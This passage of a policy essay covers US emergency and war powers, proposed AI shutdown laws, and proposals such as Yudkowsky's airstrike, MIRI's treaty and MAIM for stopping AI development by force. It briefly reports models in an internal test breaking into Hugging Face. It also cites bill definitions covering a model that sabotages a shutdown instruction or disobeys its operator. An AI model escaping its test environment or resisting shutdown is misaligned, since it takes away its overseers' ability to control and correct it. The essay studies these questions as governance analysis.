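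The president can renew a national emergency with a one-page notice, as often as he likes. There are currently 48, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The oldest on the Brennan Center's list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but the president renewed the emergency again in November 2025.

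Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, and some of the dangers cited are real. Many are tools of foreign policy, so they are poor evidence of false alarms. But they do show that a yearly deadline achieves little when the person who holds the power can also renew it.

No law defines an emergency. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reports that a declaration can unlock about 150 legal powers. Congress originally gave itself the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 it passed two resolutions to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both. It first succeeded in 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency a month earlier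 than he had planned.

### War authorizations without an end date

A week after the September 11 attacks in 2001, President Bush signed an authorization for the use of force against whoever had planned or aided them. It has no expiry date, and presidents have relied on it for operations in more than a dozen countries. Since 2014 they have also used it against Islamic State, which did not exist in 2001.

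Congress authorized the invasion of Iraq separately in October 2002. The main reason for that authorization had been discredited by 2004, and its target, Saddam Hussein, was dead by the end of 2006. Administrations of both parties still occasionally cited the Iraq authorizations for operations in the region, according to the American Society of International Law. In 2020 the Trump administration cited the 2002 authorization as legal authority for killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani.

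Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) describes Congress's repeated failures to repeal the 2002 Iraq war authorization. The House voted for repeal several times and the Senate did in 2023, but they did not pass it in the same bill until the annual defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025. That act also repealed the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War. According to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, Congress had last repealed a war authorization 55 years earlier, when it repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. Congress had passed that resolution in 1964 after reports of two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened.

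Task & Purpose (2025), a military news site, predicted that the repeal would not stop presidents from sending troops into combat at will. Ten weeks later Trump went to war with Iran without asking Congress to authorize it. A 1973 law sets a general limit of about 60 days on hostilities that Congress has not authorized, but in 2011 President Obama's lawyers avoided it by arguing that the bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities.

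### Courts and claims of urgency

Judges have often deferred to officials who say a danger is urgent, as the Supreme Court did in *Korematsu*. The litigation over the Alien Enemies Act in 2025 and 2026 shows the limits of this deference and how much it still protects a government.

The Alien Enemies Act, passed in 1798, lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". According to MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief*, presidents had used it only three times, always in declared wars. On 14 March 2025 Trump invoked it against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that he said was carrying out an incursion linked to Venezuela's government. Vladeck notes in *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* that Trump's own intelligence agencies rejected this factual claim.

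The next day the government flew Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, and did not turn the planes around when a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered it to stop. On 7 April the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders by 5 to 4, ruling that detainees had to sue individually, in the district where they were detained. But all nine justices agreed that detainees were entitled to a hearing, and the majority required advance notice. Less than two weeks later, the Court barred the government from deporting detainees held in northern Texas. In May it ruled that they must get notice and a reasonable chance to challenge their removal. TRT World's *US court blocks Trump's use of 1798 wartime law* says that the justices found 24 hours' notice inadequate.

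No court has made a final ruling on whether there was an incursion. In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, found by 2 to 1 that there was not. The full court set that ruling aside and reheard the case (La Opinión, *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes*, 2026). On 13 August 2026 the full court dismissed the case because the government had by then deported the three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. The judges did not decide whether Trump had used the law properly (ABC News, *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act*, 2026).

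Vladeck, a law professor, counts this as a defeat for the government, since there is no public sign that it has deported anyone under the Act since the first flights. That seems right in practice. The Supreme Court stopped a drastic measure within five weeks by requiring hearings, without questioning the government's assessment of the threat. But that requirement came too late for the men already in El Salvador, and a future president can invoke the Act on equally weak evidence.

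Courts elsewhere have intervened in much the same way. In 2004 Britain's highest court considered a law, passed after the 2001 attacks, that allowed the government to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Eight of the nine judges accepted, or were unwilling to reject, the government's claim that there was a public emergency. The court still ruled against the detentions, because the law let British citizens who posed the same danger go free. Parliament replaced the law within three months, but by then some of the men had been in prison for three years.

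In 1952 the Supreme Court took only eight weeks to end President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him the power. Justice Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, warned in the steel case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond (2026) applies the warning to Trump in *One Emergency After Another*, and thinks Trump has used such powers more than any predecessor.

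### Inspectors, dissenters and inquiries

Inspection is the only check considered here that directly tests whether the threat is real. Inspectors did this well in Iraq, but the war began anyway. The Alsos mission found that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb, but this did not slow the Manhattan Project. No rule required anyone to reconsider in either case when the findings arrived. The Privacy Board's report on phone records had more effect because the law used to authorize the program would expire on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it.

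Written dissents have a similar weakness. The Army's footnote on Soviet missiles and the State Department's on Iraq were largely correct, but neither changed the decision. They were useful later because they showed that officials could have known better. A dissent can affect a vote only if the people voting see it. In 2002 any senator could have read the full estimate on Iraq in a secure room, but few did.

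Inquiries after the event are too late to stop a measure, but they can make it harder to repeat. The Senate's study of CIA interrogation led to the 2015 legal limit on interrogation methods, and the 1973 committee's findings led to the National Emergencies Act. Inquiries usually report late, however. The Chilcot inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion of Iraq, and the commission on internment reported after a far longer delay.

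### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stronger kind of expiry date in a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*. He feared that after each terrorist attack politicians would pass harsher laws and never repeal them. He wanted to allow the government to detain suspects for several weeks on little evidence after a major attack, but only under a regime that tended to end. It would work as follows:

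1. The president may act alone for a week or two.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can then extend the emergency for two months.
3. The next two months require 60%, and the two after that 70%.
4. Every later extension requires 80%.

The opposition would control the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government would compensate people it had detained by mistake. After about six months, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency.

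Past votes give a rough idea of when Ackerman's schedule would block a renewal. The House approved the 2002 Iraq authorization by 296 to 133, or 69%. Bush signed it in mid-October, so the schedule would have required 60% in December and 70% in mid-February 2003. The same vote would have fallen five short in February, about a month before the invasion. Members might well have voted differently with an army waiting in Kuwait, and Ackerman designed the scheme for emergencies at home, not for wars. In 2011 the House extended the Patriot Act's expiring powers by 250 to 153, or 62%, well below the 80% the schedule would have required by then.

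The Coronavirus Act would have easily met a requirement for rising majorities, with 93% and 86% of the votes cast. But only 330 of the 650 members supported it in September 2020, so it would have ended if the requirement had counted all members. Rising majorities would not have helped Japanese Americans either. In March 1942 Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders without holding a recorded vote. An 80% majority is not hard to get when a threat frightens nearly everyone, or when the measures fall on a group with few defenders in the legislature.

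One objection is that a ready-made emergency regime invites routine use. The law professors Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that Ackerman could keep his regime separate from ordinary law. Some evidence supports the worry. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' emergency constitutions and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where a state of emergency was easier to declare or gave the executive more power. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. The result is only a correlation, and countries with weak governments may both write loose constitutions and cope badly with disasters.

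Another objection is that a slow or divided legislature may fail to deal with a real emergency. In Ackerman's first stage, the president can act without a vote during the days when speed matters most. The greater risk comes later. If a war or epidemic is still dangerous after six months, a fifth of the members could end the measures or demand favours for keeping them.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the scheme. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it, by a simple majority the first time and by 60% after that. During the pandemic the government avoided these limits by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month for two years. France got around its time limits by writing similar emergency powers into ordinary law before it ended its state of emergency in 2017, two years after the Paris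 attacks. Strict limits on one emergency power can therefore lead a government to use another with weaker limits.

### Emergency powers over AI

In 2026 legislators in several places proposed letting governments shut down dangerous AI systems. The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In the UK Parliament, Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). California's government published a plan in November, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the existing rules for a presidential emergency.

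| | Trigger | Expiry date | Outside reviewer | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | None | None before the order; report to Congress, with no deadline | To the department, then a federal court; the order stays in force |
| UK amendment | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped cause a breach posing catastrophic risk | None | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate | High Court, at least against enforcement action |
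| California plan | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | None fixed; the state lifts the order when the danger passes | Independent testers; a state investigation afterwards | Court; the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it |
| Presidential emergency | The president's judgment | One year, renewable without limit | None | Courts |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to stop or shut down a model once he determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour the developer did not intend, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The bill therefore rules out acting on a forecast alone, but it does not always require harm, because a "loss-of-control scenario" can consist of a model disobeying its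 operator in a high-stakes setting.

The bill may also not cover the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to outsiders. The department could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply because a test has to take place in a controlled environment and these models had left theirs, but the bill would still not cover the incident if the model was unreleased.

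A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department does not answer within five days, the request is treated as denied, and the company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Meanwhile it must obey the order or face fines of up to $20 million a day. It must also preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that a mistaken order could be reversed, though its customers might already have been harmed. The bill was still in committee in late November.

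Sobel described his amendment as broader than its wording supports. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he said ministers could act when there was enough evidence that things "will go wrong", and that the power would cover the development of superintelligence. But the amendment requires reasonable grounds to believe that a network is already compromised and that an AI system in use helped cause it, so it would probably not cover a dangerous system still in training.

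The British government rejected a kill switch in September, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). On 19 October it tabled its own clause. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish them if they refused. The government could use this power to find out whether a threat exists, and it would be much easier to reverse than a shutdown.

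California's plan does the most to guard against mistakes. It requires the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger. According to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*, the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act, and the shutdown procedures would cover training as well as models in use. The newspaper also reports that the plan acknowledges the difficulty of disabling models already running on other people's servers. The plan has no legal force until the state legislature acts.

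Some proposals would put the check before release instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's suggested testing regime, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with OpenAI's, in which the evaluator could not block anything. Under Anthropic's regime, the government would act on a test result that others could check rather than on an official's sense of urgency.

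The White House had already restricted some new models without waiting for such a law, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), and Lieu cited this as a reason to give the government clear authority and a process. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in December, but Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) that only a president can do that. A president's declaration could last for decades, as the one on Iran has.

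None of the three shutdown proposals sets an expiry date for its orders. California's comes closest, but it would let the officials who issued an order decide when the danger had passed, and General DeWitt's reasoning about sabotage shows how long that can take. If an order ended after 30 days unless the government showed a court new evidence, the burden of proof would fall on the officials claiming the danger. In a real emergency they should be able to meet it, since investigators would have had a month to study the preserved model.

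## Proposals to stop AI development by force

A government can order the companies within its reach to shut down an AI system, but it cannot do the same to a data centre in a country that refuses. Four proposals would have governments prepare to sabotage or destroy such a data centre. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, made the best-known one in TIME in March 2023. In 2025 MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty that permits force, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a system of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined ways to stop China in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026).

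| | Who would act | Trigger | Target | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Countries that had agreed to a worldwide ban | Intelligence that an outsider is building a large cluster of AI chips | The data centre, even in a nuclear-armed state | The allies' own declared policy |
| MIRI treaty | Members of the treaty | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence or a breach of the limits | Members and outsiders | The treaty |
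| MAIM | Any rival state | An aggressive bid to dominate through AI | The project making the bid | None; states protect themselves |
| Stokes | The United States | China about to reach AGI, or already there | Chinese AGI systems and data centres | Left for officials to work out |

Yudkowsky and the MIRI team fear that superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it. Stokes is mainly concerned with which country gains power.

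### Yudkowsky's airstrike

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of specialised chips, track every chip sold, and lower the legal limit on computing power as algorithms became more efficient. He said members of the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it was building a cluster. He also said nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

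Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. Yudkowsky replied that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The risk he meant was that a nuclear-armed target might retaliate against a conventional strike. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that threatening a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

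He also argued for announcing the threat well in advance, because he thinks both world wars began partly through uncertainty about what would make countries fight. If Britain, the United States and China believed that a Russian cluster might kill everyone, Russia ought to know that they would destroy it. He said this would hold even if they were wrong about the danger. This is sensible advice for avoiding misunderstanding, since Russia has to deal with what the others believe. But a public commitment also makes a false alarm harder to withdraw, because a government that has promised to strike will look weak if it stops to check.

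### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI team imagined a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

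Most of the draft deals with inspection, tracking chips and restricting research. It provides for force in an article on protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing facilities. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, and any action must be necessary and proportionate. They may not use the treaty as a pretext for conquest or regime change. These conditions resemble the UN panel's criteria for the use of force and are the most careful in any of the four proposals. But the article applies to non-members as well as members, which raises the legal problem that Yudkowsky conceded.

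### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. The paper argues that a state with a large lead in AI could threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage its project before it gained that lead. They might first corrupt a training run covertly, then bomb data centres if that failed. Because each state would expect this, none would try to gain such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they propose that governments tell each other what steps they might take, put data centres far from cities and make them easier for outsiders to observe.

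Proponents of MAIM compare it with nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. The comparison fails because a country that has suffered a nuclear attack knows it, whereas a country enforcing MAIM has to act on an estimate of how close a rival is to building something that nobody has built. That estimate can be wrong, as American estimates of Soviet missiles were, and the country might bomb a harmless project. More openness would help because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Better inspectors have the same effect in the model of preventive war in the section on Iraq.

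Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, so he runs the kind of project that MAIM is supposed to restrain. In 2026 he wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that companies would probably have to leave their default path, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### What Stokes wrote and what he said

In his report, Stokes asks how China and the United States would behave if AGI were imminent or already existed, but he does not forecast AGI. In the executive summary and its list of recommendations, he advises officials to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He does not mention bombing there.

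In passages quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes lists options beginning with sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs "the final option" and the most dangerous. According to other press accounts, he wants the government to consider preventive strikes, made before China has AGI, and to weigh the risk that they would start a general war. At an online event a week after the report came out, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

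The headlines blurred the difference between preparing an option and recommending it. TechRadar also wrongly wrote that the report suggests AGI is inevitable. Stokes had talked about working back from the science to the policy when explaining how an earlier generation of officials learned about nuclear weapons. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the phrase an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start.

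The newspaper's main objection, which does not depend on that misreading, is that talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism", and that if one country may call another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, such facilities are exposed in every country. It also noted that former CNAS staff often go into government. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, similarly called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how someone might use them in future, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

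Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to find uses for it that worked and were worth the cost. He also finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for AI researchers in China that it is in Silicon Valley, though Beijing is giving it more priority. If he is right, China building AGI first would do limited harm, and the race may be partly imaginary, as the race with Germany was. A strike on China's AGI would also not remove the risk of people losing control of AGI if the attacking country kept building its own.

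### The case for force

The argument for force is much stronger when the feared loss is human extinction. In that case, a ban in the United States and Europe would not protect anybody while another country kept developing AI. Companies could move there, and members of an agreement would be reluctant to give up a valuable technology that outsiders were free to develop. A government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and safe could put up with sanctions for a few years. But it might not start if it expected to lose its data centre to an attack.

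Yudkowsky's defenders add that the threat might never have to be carried out. Once the major powers had agreed on a ban, smaller countries would probably close a forbidden cluster when asked, or after sanctions. Even an attack might do little harm. Unlike a nuclear plant, a data centre contains no radioactive material, and an attacker could warn the staff to leave, because nobody can move 100,000 chips and their power supply overnight. If a raid killed few people and had a fair chance of preventing extinction, refusing to launch it would be hard to defend.

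Not everyone who expects disaster is on the fringe. Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation board member whose estimate for next year appeared in the first section, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly even. He asks for transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and slower development, and explains why simply shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. His example shows that a person can make a frightening forecast without proposing force, though Yudkowsky would answer that milder measures fail without it.

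A threat can work without being carried out only if the target believes that the attack will come if it disobeys and won't come if it obeys. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons but could not prove it. A country with no forbidden training run would also be unable to prove its compliance without letting inspectors in, and a country that has stayed out of the treaty has probably refused them.

### Members and outsiders

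The UN Charter bars states from using or threatening force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Yudkowsky's announcement and MAIM's escalation ladder are therefore legally doubtful even without any bombing, although lawyers disagree about when cyber sabotage counts as force.

A country that joins an AI treaty could change its legal position by agreeing to inspections and consenting in advance to other members disabling an illegal cluster on its territory. This is contested, because a government that decides to cheat will presumably withdraw its consent. Cyprus accepted something similar in a 1960 treaty that gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to take action to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still there. Lawyers have argued ever since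 about whether the treaty permitted force. Letting each member of an AI treaty judge for itself when to act would invite the same trouble.

Under the law of treaties, an agreement cannot bind a country that has not joined it. Bombing that country's data centre would be a preventive attack, however many countries approved. The members could ask the Security Council to authorise it, and if the United States and China led the coalition, as the MIRI team proposes, the Council might well agree to act against a smaller state. It could not authorise an attack on the United States or China, because both have vetoes. In Stokes's scenario, one of them attacks the other without any agreement.

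Yudkowsky cites Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent and says that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The Iraqi records leave that in doubt, and the raid is an even weaker legal precedent because it did not enforce a treaty. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors, while Israel had never joined, and the Security Council condemned the raid.

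Some of Yudkowsky's defenders prefer a comparison with biological weapons. They think a country that stayed out of the 1972 treaty banning them and openly built them could expect retaliation, perhaps even military. They may be right, but the treaty itself provides only for a complaint to the Security Council. When the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale, no country attacked its laboratories.

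### Can anyone tell what a data centre is doing?

A large AI training data centre would be easy to find. According to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, training can require clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and a single run could soon draw up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Satellites can see construction that large, and Brookings notes that data centres are costly to conceal.

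It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the institute says that answering takes about half as much power. A gigawatt site running at half load could be doing either. There might also be little warning. On the assumption used above, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ operations, in 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours. Inspectors inside the building could check records that a spy satellite cannot show.

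Yudkowsky's trigger is the existence of a large cluster outside the agreement, whatever its owner intends to run on it. This is easier to verify than intent and would miss fewer threats, but it would produce many more false alarms, since a large cluster might be forecasting the weather or serving hospitals. He would answer that the owner could avoid an attack by keeping the cluster small or joining the agreement. American analysts made a related choice during the missile gap when they inferred Soviet intentions from what Soviet factories could produce.

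Acting on MAIM or Stokes's proposal requires knowing that a rival is close to AGI or superintelligence, as well as where it is being built. No physical sign marks the approach. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment, and the requirements for a bomb were roughly known. Stokes warns that AGI may emerge gradually or without outsiders noticing, and recommends that the United States develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, which implies that it doesn't have one. A commentary published by CNAS (2025) went further and argued for starting from humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Researchers have become more confident since then, but they still disagree about what would count as AGI.

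Better algorithms make chip counts a less reliable measure of AI capability. If researchers find a method that needs half as many operations for the same result, each chip can do the work of two. A limit set in operations therefore has to keep falling to have the same effect, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. An attacker who knew the exact size of a rival's cluster could still misjudge what the rival was able to train.

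### How much time a strike would buy

One researcher estimated that strikes on computing power would delay superintelligence in the United States or China by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if the attack came in the last year before the country would otherwise have built it.

The model starts with a forecast of how many chips each country will have. China has about 14% of the world's computing power, falling to 9% by the time of the attack as smuggling and other supply routes close. The model assumes that computing power also speeds up research on algorithms, so destroying chips slows progress in two ways. It then removes some of the chips and compares the projected dates for superintelligence with and without the attack. Several versions vary the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the chip factories, and whether it keeps bombing.

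Bombing only the data centres would achieve little, even if it destroyed 90% of a country's chips, because new chips would soon outnumber those destroyed. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 units of computing power and that its total multiplies by 2.5 each year, so it adds 150 units in the first year and 375 in the second. If a strike left it with 10 units, it would be back at 100 in about seven months, and it would reach 250 about three months later than it would have without the strike. If the attacker also cut chip production by 90%, getting back to 100 units would take almost two and a half years.

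In the model, destroying chip factories likewise causes a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early, because later most of the chips a country needs are already installed. The longest delays come from destroying 90% of the existing chips, hitting the factories, and then destroying 90% of the new chips every month, which amounts to an open-ended bombing campaign.

The defender's government could also cancel most of the effect of a single combined strike on data centres and factories by taking over 90% of the surviving chips, giving them to the leading company and no longer serving ordinary customers. After a smaller attack, such as one on the factories alone, the same response could leave the leading company with more computing power for research than if nobody had attacked.

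These results depend on assumptions that favour the defender. The model assumes that the government continues at full speed and funds new data centres when private investors are scared off, and that the attacker strikes only computing hardware, sparing power stations and researchers. It also allows AI to speed up its own development, which shortens the delay that strikes can cause near the end. A frightened government might instead negotiate, and its public might turn against the project.

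The model also concerns great powers racing each other. A small country defying a worldwide ban would be worse off, because the coalition in MIRI's treaty would control nearly all advanced chip production, and the country might not be able to replace a lost cluster for many years. Force would therefore be considerably more useful for enforcing an agreement among the main chip producers than for stopping China or the United States. The same control over chips would also make force less necessary, because the coalition could prevent a country from buying 100,000 chips in the first place.

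The value of the delay depends on how people use it. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years. A three-year delay would be a tenth of that, so strikes would help only if they led to an agreement, and an attack is a poor way to begin negotiations. The country attacked would probably move its AI work into hardened sites under military control and give priority to weapons that could prevent another attack, which would leave less room for caution. Iraq responded similarly, on a smaller scale, when Saddam pursued a secret nuclear programme after the Osirak strike.

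Timing is also a problem. An early attack does the most damage to future production and has the fewest targets to hit, but it comes when there is little evidence that the rival is close to anything. By the time the evidence is good, much of the benefit is gone. In the first section's terms, r falls while the attacker waits to find out p. This is a reason to strike early, but it also means that the most effective strikes would rest on the weakest threat estimates.

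### Iran's attacks on data centres

Iran has already bombed commercial data centres, though for ordinary wartime reasons. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, perhaps because a drone struck nearby. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

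The drones were cheap, but Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from its own fire-suppression systems. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* judged the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, from banking to consumer services. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, Iran hit the Bahrain facilities again in March and April, and Amazon expected full restoration to take months. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) explains that operators had built data centers to keep out intruders, not drones and missiles.

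The United States and Israel also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*), and on 11 March a strike hit another that held salary data for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iranian state media said that the Bahrain centre supported American military and intelligence operations. If that was true, it might have been a lawful target in wartime, because the laws of war allow attacks on civilian property that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action. Those laws govern how a war is fought, and would not give a country at peace the right to start one.

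TechRadar cites the Iranian strikes as a sign that bombing is fairly effective at neutralising AI systems. The strikes do confirm that data centres are fragile. But the buildings hit in the Gulf provided cloud services to companies, and nobody has shown that the attacks stopped an advanced training run or delayed AI development anywhere. Amazon's customers could move some of their work to other countries, and the owner of a training run might be able to do the same. Iran was also attacking a few undefended sites in small states without nuclear weapons.

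### Attacking a nuclear-armed country

When Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither country had nuclear weapons or many ways to hit back. In 1964 President Johnson's advisers opposed attacking China, even though it had not yet tested a bomb. But nuclear-armed states have absorbed conventional attacks without using their nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers the next month. So a nuclear reply to a raid on one data centre is far from certain, and Yudkowsky can reasonably argue that some risk of one is tolerable if the alternative is extinction.

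Slowing a great power would take much more than one raid. The delay model includes several dozen targets, among them chip factories and data centres across mainland China, and some would need several hits each. A Chinese attack on the United States would be almost impossible, because China would have more targets to reach and has less ability to strike far from home. Any attempt to cut off America's chips would also involve Taiwan, where most of them are made. A government bombed on that scale could not easily know that the attacker meant to stop at computers, especially if it believed that the other side would soon be able to disarm it using superintelligence.

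Under the decision rule from the first section, the argument depends on how likely the strikes are to prevent extinction. Ignoring ordinary costs, suppose that a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. If the strikes have a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war and a 50% chance of preventing extinction for good, they are justified when the probability of extinction without them is above 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 10%. If they only delay AI development by a few years, and the delay has a 5% chance of preventing extinction, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05, or 100%, so no forecast could justify them.

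When the TIME article came out, one commenter who was afraid of AGI granted that the plan made sense for someone 99% sure of doom, but called it insane for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Under the first set of figures, a 20% chance would be enough to justify the plan, while under the second even 99% would not. Whether a strike would lead to anything lasting matters at least as much as the likelihood of catastrophe, which is what people usually argue about. The delay model suggests that a strike against a great power probably would not.

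Some alternatives do not involve attacking anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes that a country build an AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand a rival's arrival at AGI. This responds to the concern about a rival's power in Stokes and MAIM, and it would cost much less than a war if the rival turned out not to be close to AGI. It does not answer Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody would survive.

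## What the cases imply for acting on AI catastrophe forecasts

People who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to face choices such as whether to join an AI company, publish a warning or delay a training run, and few will have to decide whether to bomb a data centre. Several writers have drawn advice for the more common choices from the cases above.

### Belfield's advice

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield feared that his readers, people who work on AI risk, would one day decide that a dangerous rival had a real chance, above 10%, of reaching AGI first, and would call for a crash programme to beat it. His example was a programme that matched the Manhattan Project at its peak by spending 0.4% of American output, or about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not racing, the programme would mainly bring AGI forward before anyone knew how to make it safe.

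Belfield thought people working on AI risk resembled the RAND analysts who had believed in the missile gap. Daniel Ellsberg recalled that his RAND colleagues thought they were literally saving the world, talked about nothing else at lunch and came and went all night. When he gave an opinion at an early meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong", and Ellsberg felt that he had found a home. Belfield saw the same sense of mission, blunt argument, high starting salaries and lack of diversity in the AI risk field. The RAND analysts show that clever and sincere people can share a false premise for years. But the resemblance is not evidence that people working on AI risk are wrong, since the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in a similar atmosphere in 1942, when their fear of a German bomb was reasonable.

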